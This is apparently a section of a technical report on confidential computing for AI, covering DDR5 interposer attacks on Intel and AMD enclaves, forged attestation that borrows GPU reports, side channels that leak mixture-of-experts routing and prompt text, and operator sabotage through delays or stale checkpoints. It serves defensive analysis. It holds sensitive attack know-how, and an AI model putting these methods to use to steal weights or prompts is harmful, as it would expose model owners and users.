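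| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | A listening interposer for under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and a signing key from a SEV-SNP VM |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | An interposer for $159, installed in minutes | A TDX victim's memory in the default mode, and false TDX measurements in both modes |

The prices leave out the researchers' time, which was surely the larger cost. But the DDRop team has released its board designs and firmware, so the next attacker will not have to repeat most of that work. Some attacks do not require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack (2026) that extracts the secret behind attestation on an older generation of AMD's EPYC processors.

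### Borrowing a GPU's report

An NVIDIA GPU's report does not identify the VM that requested it, so the verifier relies on the CPU's quote to show that trusted software is passing the report on. An operator who can forge the quote can run other software instead and present a fresh, valid report from a GPU somewhere else.

Chuang and colleagues did this with dstack, Phala's software kit for running containers under TDX. They presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. A host for Jupyter notebooks (interactive documents that run code) and a front end for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

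A key broker that checks both reports would have released the weights' decryption key. The attacker could then have decrypted them on an ordinary computer, perhaps without owning an H100. A user's encrypted connection would also have ended at a machine whose operator could read every prompt.

The designs for binding a GPU to a VM would only partly help. If the CPU's side attests to the connection, as with TDISP, an attacker who can forge a quote can forge that attestation too. A GPU report that included the VM's public key would be better. Nobody is known to have extracted a GPU's key, so the attacker would have to attach a real GPU in confidential mode. But the VM could still be unprotected, and the prompts and weights pass through it before they reach the GPU.

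Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding evidence to the network connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying a client to another machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, is more hopeful, arguing that the stronger methods, which cover the server's certificate, fail only if a private key leaks, and that such a leak normally requires a physical attack. An operator with access to the memory slots could still attempt one.

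### The reply that physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD had both declared attacks like these out of scope before they were published. Intel (2025) cites its 2021 paper on the limits of AES-XTS, which gives limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access and no protection against tampering or replay. Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the newer attack does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation, for the same reason.

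Schneier (2025) rejects this reply in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. He accepts that the attacks require physical access, but calls that "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Both sides have a point, and which one matters depends on the customer.

A hospital that rents GPUs from a large cloud provider might worry about other tenants, remote intruders and curious administrators, none of whom can reach a memory slot. It already trusts the provider's physical security, so the vendors' reply is reasonable for the hospital, and confidential computing still removes a good deal of risk.

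The reply fails when the operator is the adversary. Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain services let any machine with a valid attestation join, regardless of its location, so that users do not have to trust an operator. The anonymous providers who rent out GPUs through Manifold Labs are in a similar position to these machines' operators. A state that hosts a rival's models, or that has promised a rival not to train certain models, has unlimited time to tamper with its own servers. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes that users have to trust the machine's location, which ordinary attestation does not describe.

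Insiders fall between these cases. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, lists data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as ways an attacker could reach a motherboard. De Meulemeester and colleagues add tampering during delivery and access compelled by the authorities. A technician with access to the racks but no administrator rights would lack the software control that DDRop and TEE.fail need, so a provider can reduce the risk from insiders by never giving one person both. Separating the two doesn't protect customers if the provider itself decides to attack.

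NVIDIA is in the most awkward position of the three because it aims to hide the CPU's memory bus from interposers but relies on Intel's or AMD's encryption to do so, and both companies disclaim this protection. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's white paper could easily expect more protection than the server provides. NVIDIA is not known to have released a fix for borrowed reports since TEE.fail. It could add a VM's key to the GPU's report, but it cannot fix the CPU's memory encryption.

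### One stolen key in a cluster

The customer with 128 rented servers has more to lose. If its verifier accepts any genuine Intel CPU with approved software, an attacker doesn't need physical access to the cluster. The attacker can buy a server of a supported type, or get at a poorly guarded one anywhere in the world, extract its key and forge a quote for a 129th member.

In a test, Chuang and colleagues attacked the TEE on a single node of Secret, a blockchain network whose validating machines all share one master key, and obtained that key. A cluster has the same weakness if every server receives the same key to the weights.

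A list of permitted machines prevents the remote attack, so the attacker has to tamper with one of the 128 servers. As Sakurai explains, the chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to its chip's identity, so someone who steals a key can forge measurements but cannot impersonate a different chip. DDRop's false measurements also carry the identity of the attacker's own CPU.

Tampering with one server out of 128 may not be hard. As an invented example, suppose each server has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that someone tampers with its memory, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 128 is tampered with in a year is then 1 − 0.999¹²⁸, or 12%. For 1,000 servers it is 63%. Whatever the real rate, a larger cluster gives an insider more machines to choose from.

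The owner can limit how much of the model one false member of the cluster obtains. If pipeline parallelism puts a quarter of a trillion-parameter model on each of four servers, the owner can encrypt each quarter with its own key, so that a false member obtains 250 gigabytes of weights instead of 1,000. The key broker must also record which machine received which quarter, or the same machine could request all four. This does not work in data-parallel training, where every server holds a full copy.

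### Stronger memory encryption

The direct remedy is to encrypt memory with a counter for every block. Intel's SGX did this on consumer chips, changing the encryption at every write, but Sakurai notes that Intel discontinued it partly because it was slow. Chuang and colleagues link Intel's weaker server design to its wish to protect a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

The overhead of this protection grows with the size of the memory. In a simple design, each 64-byte line of memory gets an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag, which take up 250 gigabytes for every terabyte protected. An attacker could replay old counters too, so another level of counters has to protect those, and so on up to a single value inside the chip. If each line holds eight counters, 512 megabytes needs eight levels and a terabyte needs 12. The CPU can keep the upper levels in its cache, but a read from a rarely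 used address may require several more reads before the CPU can verify the result.

Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the encryption engine in current CPUs, so customers cannot expect an update to fix it. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

Two measures offer partial protection. Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have an optional mode that adds cryptographic tags to memory. Intel recommends this mode against aliasing, and it stops DDRop from reading or altering another customer's VM. It does not stop attackers from falsifying the measurement of their own VM, and the tags have no effect on a device that only observes memory traffic. Software can also put a 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data so that no ciphertext repeats, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post.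 This doubles the memory the data takes up, which is acceptable for a few keys but hardly for a model's weights.

### Vouching for the place

Since the CPUs will stay as they are for years, most new defences are designed to establish who controls the machine. *Mind the Gap* describes this as having two roots of trust, one from the chip maker and one from the data-centre operator.

| Scheme | Who vouches for a machine | CPUs | Main weakness |
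|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD | Other organisations apparently cannot use it |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, or someone who signs for the owner | Intel | It has no built-in way to revoke an endorsement |
| *Proof of Cloud*, the research design | The provider, through a Trusted Platform Module | Confidential VMs on hosts with such a module | The module is one more thing to attack |
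| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations, by majority vote | Any with a chip identity | Registering a machine is slow and costly |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation, with its own certificates | Intel, AMD and Arm | It is a prototype |

Both approaches add negligible delay for a server that attests once an hour. Sakurai measured about 5 milliseconds for the extra check in *TEE Anchor*, and cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for a quote from the module that Rezabek and colleagues use.

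Revocation matters more, because a machine may be sold or a technician may turn out to be dishonest. Intel's draft standard, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), relies on expiry dates instead. Intel's tool makes endorsements last five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods. An organisation that uses *TEE Anchor* can publish a revocation list on the day it discovers a problem. In both cases somebody first has to notice the attack, and checking the victim's attestation would not reveal DDRop, which leaves it unchanged.

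Every scheme except the Alliance's relies on an organisation's word about its own premises. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines. That suits the hospital well and would have stopped the forged dstack deployments, but it gives no protection against the organisation itself. The Alliance asks more of an operator, since its members may witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags before adding it to a shared register. This comes closest to what two rival states would need, though they would want their own inspectors instead of the Alliance's members.

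### Seals, alarms and guards

A register records where each chip is on the day of the visit, but it doesn't show whether someone later slips a small board under a memory module. Intel requires a server to have at least eight modules to use TDX, so the 128 servers have at least 1,024 places to hide such a board. Inspectors might have noticed earlier DDR5 devices because they needed a slower memory bus, but DDRop runs at full speed.

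Tamper-evident seals would show that someone had opened a server. This may be enough for an agreement between states, where the aim is to find out whether the host has cheated, even if inspectors discover the broken seal a month later. For an owner of secret weights, that discovery would come too late, because nobody can take back a copy. Protecting weights requires an enclosure that erases its keys when it is opened, as in some hardware security modules, the small hardened computers that banks use to store keys. Such an enclosure around a server would hamper cooling and repairs, as a sealed rack would, and each false alarm would stop the job. Inspectors would also have to examine the memory before closing the enclosure, in case the interposer was already in the server when it arrived.

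Guards and cameras are less elegant but available now. For a developer that runs its own data centre, a rule that nobody opens a server alone probably reduces insider risk more than any of the cryptographic schemes in the table. If the parties are rivals, both would need guards present at all hours, because DDRop takes only minutes to install.

### HBM, NVLink and the switches

No publicly known attack has read the HBM of a working data-centre GPU or tapped a live NVLink connection. All five attacks in the first table targeted CPU memory, which sits in sockets, follows a public standard and can be probed with second-hand test equipment. HBM has no sockets, but it holds data in plaintext, so an attacker who reached that data would not need repeated ciphertexts or stale data to read it.

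NVIDIA also justifies leaving NVLink unencrypted on Hopper servers by arguing that it is difficult to tap. Attacks on the memory bus give reason for caution, because TEE.fail had to slow the bus down to suit old laboratory equipment, but DDRop ran at full speed eleven months later. Attacking NVLink would still cost far more, probably too much for a hobbyist but not for a state.

The exposed cables of a Blackwell rack depend on encryption for protection against physical taps. If that encryption uses AES-GCM with message counters, as the PCIe link does, an attacker tapping the cables would not see repeated ciphertexts and could not replay old data, so the weaknesses of CPU memory encryption would not apply. NVIDIA has not published enough to confirm this. On Hopper, a fake switch would fail attestation, but a tap soldered next to a genuine switch would read plaintext without changing any attestation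 measurement.

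## What can an observer learn from encrypted traffic between chips?

AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the message it encrypts, and the message's destination stays unencrypted so that switches can deliver it. Anyone watching an encrypted link can therefore record how much data crosses it, when, and between which chips. The H100's CPU-GPU traffic leaks similar metadata, but a cluster has many more links to watch. On a Blackwell server, an operator who controls the NVSwitches can measure the traffic they forward. The operator usually also owns every network switch between servers, and can measure that traffic too.

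No publicly known experiment has recovered prompts or weights from encrypted traffic between GPUs in confidential mode. Researchers have shown separately that the pattern of activity inside some models reveals the text they are processing, and that programs on ordinary servers can observe each other's NVLink traffic. Nobody has publicly combined the two techniques against a confidential cluster, so the risk to such clusters can only be inferred for now.

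### Working out a model's shape

With tensor parallelism, the GPUs exchange the same amount of data for every token. An observer of this traffic can therefore learn little about the content of a prompt, but can infer the model's dimensions. Suppose an observer counts 160 all-reduces per token and works out that each one sums 16 kilobytes. At two all-reduces per layer and two bytes per number, the model has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers, which matches Llama 3.1 70B. In data-parallel training, 140 gigabytes of gradients would similarly point to 70 billion parameters.

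These calculations are hypothetical, but researchers have made similar inferences on other hardware. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) shows that bandwidth use can reveal a model's structure even when encryption hides the memory addresses. An attacker can measure bandwidth with performance counters or, without special privileges, by running a program that competes for it. *FLARE* (2025) infers a model's architecture from network metadata alone when wireless devices train the model together. Link encryption may therefore not be enough to keep an architecture secret, although none of this reveals the weights.

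An observer can also estimate the length of prompts and answers, because a longer prompt causes larger exchanges and each generated token causes another round of exchanges. The operator may not need to observe the internal links to do this. *Whisper Leak* (2025) infers the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that carry the answer to the user.

### Which experts a token visits

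Traffic from mixture-of-experts models reveals more because it depends on the text. At each layer, a small router chooses a few sub-networks, called experts, for each token. If the experts are on different GPUs, the router's choice determines where the token's data goes.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and every token uses four experts per layer. Suppose an operator spreads each layer's experts evenly over eight GPUs, and GPU 1 is handling one user's token. At one layer, the router picks two experts on GPU 3, one on GPU 6 and one on GPU 8, so GPU 1 sends the token's data to those three GPUs and nothing to the other four. An observer cannot read the encrypted data but can see which GPUs it goes to at each of the 24 layers.

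A token can go to any combination of up to four of the seven other GPUs, which gives 99 possible patterns per layer, or at most 6.6 bits of information. Over 24 layers, that is at most 159 bits, while identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits. The actual information is much lower, because the choices at different layers are correlated and depend on the surrounding text. Still, limiting an observer to seeing which GPUs receive a token, and not which experts, would not by itself make it impossible to recover the token.

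In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tested how much text an attacker could recover by knowing exactly which experts were selected for each token. They trained a decoder on the expert choices for 100 million tokens of web text. On new 32-token passages, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens. A simpler decoder that decoded each token separately recovered 63.1%.

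These figures are for an attacker who already knows all four experts at every layer. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest that when experts are on separate machines, an attacker might only need to detect which GPU is active, but they did not test this. They also did not measure accuracy with some layers missing or systematically examine longer texts.

The attacker needs training examples that pair known text with the traffic it causes. An operator could create them by sending its own prompts to the service as an ordinary customer while recording the traffic on the links. Keeping the model's weights secret would not prevent this.

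Batching is a bigger obstacle. When a server handles 128 requests together, each message between GPUs contains data for many tokens, so the observer sees only totals. The same happens when a model processes all the tokens of one prompt at once. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls these totals the expert load and examines whether they still depend on the subject of a prompt. The loads were recorded directly inside DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 1,664 experts across 26 layers. Loads differed significantly for 353 experts between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, and for 85 experts between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer.

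The totals for a single prompt can therefore reveal its topic, but totals over many customers' prompts should reveal much less about any one prompt. A confidential service is probably most exposed at quiet times, when it has only one request to process. Even then, the observer needs timing precise enough to separate the model's layers. A 60-layer model that generates a token every 6 milliseconds spends about 0.1 milliseconds on each layer. A physical tap could separate them, but a switch counter that software reads once a second could not.

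### Attacks on ordinary shared GPUs

Ding and colleagues also carried out a full attack, in which a malicious process spied on a model running on the same machine. The process used the GPU's performance counters and its cache of recent address translations. Other researchers have attacked the links between GPUs. None of these experiments used confidential mode.

*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses NVLink to reach another GPU's cache. The attacker's program fills part of that cache with its own data, waits, and times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means the victim's program has pushed the data out. The researchers used these timings to identify the victim's application and, in a simple test, to work out how many neurons a neural network had in one layer.

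*Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) measured congestion on NVLink. A small transfer took about 28,000 clock cycles when the link was idle and 68,000 when another program was using it. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues) found that partitions of one GPU share its PCIe bandwidth even under NVIDIA's strictest isolation between them.

Several of these experiments built a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs communicate through a side effect such as congestion. The channel's speed is a useful measure of how much information a leak can carry.

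| Study | Hardware | Attacker's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | An RTX A6000 and an AMD workstation CPU | A process on the same machine | 99.8% success in inferring private inputs from health records, and 92.8% in reconstructing answers |
| Dutta and colleagues | A server with eight P100s | An ordinary user on a different GPU | A covert channel of 3.95 megabytes per second with 1.3% errors, and identification of applications |
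| Zhang and colleagues | Two V100s | An ordinary user on the other GPU | A covert channel of 45.5 kilobits per second with 3.22% errors, and visibly different traces for four scientific programs |
| Miao and colleagues | A partitioned server GPU | A program in another partition | A covert channel between partitions |

Confidential mode should block most of these attacks. The cache attack requires the attacker to place data in the victim GPU's memory, which the firewall prevents. The mode also turns off the performance counters, and a multi-GPU customer on Hopper does not share the server with other customers.

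Leaks through congestion are harder to rule out, because a busy switch delays ciphertext just as it delays plaintext. Tenants who share a Blackwell server may also share its NVSwitches, and tenants in a cluster usually share a network. They might be able to use these delays to measure each other's activity, though nobody has demonstrated this with confidential mode on.

Covert channels would also matter if malicious code got into the confidential VM, for instance through a compromised software library. The code could signal to the operator by varying when it sends encrypted messages. At 45.5 kilobits per second, leaking the weights of a trillion-parameter model at one byte each would take more than five years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take 6 milliseconds, and the operator may already store the weights encrypted with it. Link encryption can't prevent this, so the customer depends on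 checking the software before it enters the VM.

### An attack with the CPU's protection turned on

In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) recovered text from a language model running inside an Intel TDX confidential VM. The model ran on the CPU, so the attack involved no GPU or link between chips. It is relevant because it exploits a weakness that expert routing also has, which is that different tokens use different parts of the model.

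The model's serving software, PowerInfer, saves time by skipping the weights of inactive neurons. The host cannot read those weights in the VM's memory, but it can block a memory page and see when the VM tries to use it. By watching 100 neurons in the first layer, the researchers reconstructed prompts and answers almost word for word. The reconstructions scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a text-similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The attack slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%.

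The attacker needed a copy of the base model. The attack still worked when the customer had adapted the model with secret added weights, but the attacker then had to watch 400 neurons.

This result makes the danger to mixture-of-experts models more credible because the attacker saw only whether each neuron was active. But the host got an exact record by controlling access to each memory page, while an observer of GPU links would have to infer the routing from noisier measurements.

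### What padding costs

NVIDIA's defences mostly limit the measurement tools available to software. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that confidential mode disables JTAG, a hardware debugging interface. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that it also restricts fine-grained timers and stops NVIDIA's profiler from tracing GPU programs. The researchers could still time their tests with another clock on the GPU, so these restrictions make timing attacks harder but do not rule them out. They do not protect against an operator who taps a link, because the operator can use its own clock. Giving one customer the whole server removes the risk from other customers sharing it, but not the risk from the operator.

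Padding hides the sizes of individual messages by adding dummy data until all messages are the same size. If a GPU sends seven messages that average 40 kilobytes and pads each to 100 kilobytes, the total grows 2.5-fold, from 280 to 700 kilobytes.

This is close to what the gpt-oss-20b example would need. If the router used all experts equally, a token would go to three of the seven other GPUs on average. Sending it to all seven would hide the router's choice but multiply the traffic by about 2.3. Each GPU would also have to return a result of the same size, real or dummy. Traffic would increase more in larger systems. If a model uses eight experts per token and spreads its experts over a 72-GPU rack, a token needs at most eight of the 71 other GPUs, so sending it to all of them would increase traffic at least about ninefold.

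The time that padding adds depends on the size of the messages. In the B200 study, encrypted all-to-all exchanges on four GPUs ran at 130 gigabytes per second. At that speed, the extra 420 kilobytes take 3.2 microseconds, which is modest compared with the 14.5 microseconds needed for a short encrypted write to another GPU. For long prompts, the messages could be a thousand times larger, and each exchange would take 3.2 milliseconds longer. A 24-layer model needs two exchanges per layer, one to reach the experts and one to return the results, so the user would wait about 0.15 seconds longer for the first token. Padding therefore seems to add little delay while a model generates an answer, but it could noticeably slow the processing of long prompts.

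*CipherGenome* (2026) provides some evidence that padding can hide routing. It lets untrusted servers run the experts of a 15.1-billion-parameter genome model on homomorphically encrypted data. With padding at each layer, along with other changes, an observer could guess the routing barely better than chance. The result does not show how much overhead padding would add on NVLink.

Padding hides the size of a message but not how much computation the receiving GPU does on it. A GPU that gets only dummy data may finish sooner and use less power, which the operator may be able to measure because it controls the power supply. Nuriyev and Kulp therefore suggest adding dummy computation. They also suggest adding randomness to the routing or periodically shuffling the experts, but they did not measure the overhead of any of these defences. They found that random errors in the observed expert choices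 made text recovery less accurate but did not prevent it.

Constant-rate traffic keeps every link carrying the same amount of data at all times by filling the gaps with dummy messages, so an observer cannot tell a long prompt from a short one or a busy hour from a quiet one. If the service normally used 10% of that rate, its traffic would grow tenfold. A lower rate would waste less bandwidth but delay bursts of real data. Few customers would accept constant-rate traffic on every link, and NVIDIA is not known to offer it.

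A customer could instead split each expert across all the GPUs, so that the traffic no longer depends on the router's choice. But this is tensor parallelism, which tends to lose more speed in confidential mode than the arrangement that exposes routing, where whole experts sit on separate GPUs. Most services already mix many users' requests in each batch for efficiency, so for them this is the more practical first defence.

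### Delaying and dropping messages

An operator who cannot read a message can still interfere with its delivery. If the receiver keeps a strict message count, as on NVIDIA's encrypted PCIe link, it should detect most interference.

| What the operator does | What the receiver notices |
|---|---|
| Alters a message | The tag check fails |
| Replays or reorders messages | The count does not match, so the tag check fails |
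| Drops one message | The next message fails its check. If none follows, the receiver waits until a time limit |
| Delays every message on a link | Nothing, unless the delay exceeds a time limit |
| Cuts the link or the power | The connection times out |

NVIDIA has not published enough to confirm that encrypted NVLink behaves this way. Some network protocols, including IPsec, are designed to accept messages that arrive slightly out of order. The PCIe flaws disclosed by the CERT Coordination Center show that a receiver may accept stale data despite the encryption.

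AES-GCM doesn't check when a message arrives, so a delayed message is still valid. In synchronised training, every server waits for the slowest. If a training step takes ten seconds and the operator delays one server's data by one second each time, every step takes 10% longer for all 1,024 GPUs in a 128-server cluster. The customer can measure the slowdown but may not be able to tell whether sabotage or a congested switch caused it. Delays could also help an eavesdropper by separating messages that normally overlap.

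Gu and colleagues leave denial of service out of scope because cryptography can't make the operator deliver messages or keep the power on. A larger cluster has more places to attack this way, because losing one server or link can stop a job that depends on all of them.

Restarting a stopped job also creates a risk to integrity. The operator stores the encrypted checkpoints and could return one from last week, whose authentication tag is still valid. The training software would continue from this outdated model unless it checked the checkpoint against a record outside the operator's control. The key broker could keep such a record and release a key only for the latest checkpoint.

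An operator who recognised a safety test from its traffic could also distort the audit by interrupting the test whenever it ran. A public registry that listed only finished tests would not show these interruptions, but recording the start of each test would reveal that results were missing. The customer needs a second operator with a copy of the encrypted data and enough servers to take over to guarantee that a test or training run can finish.
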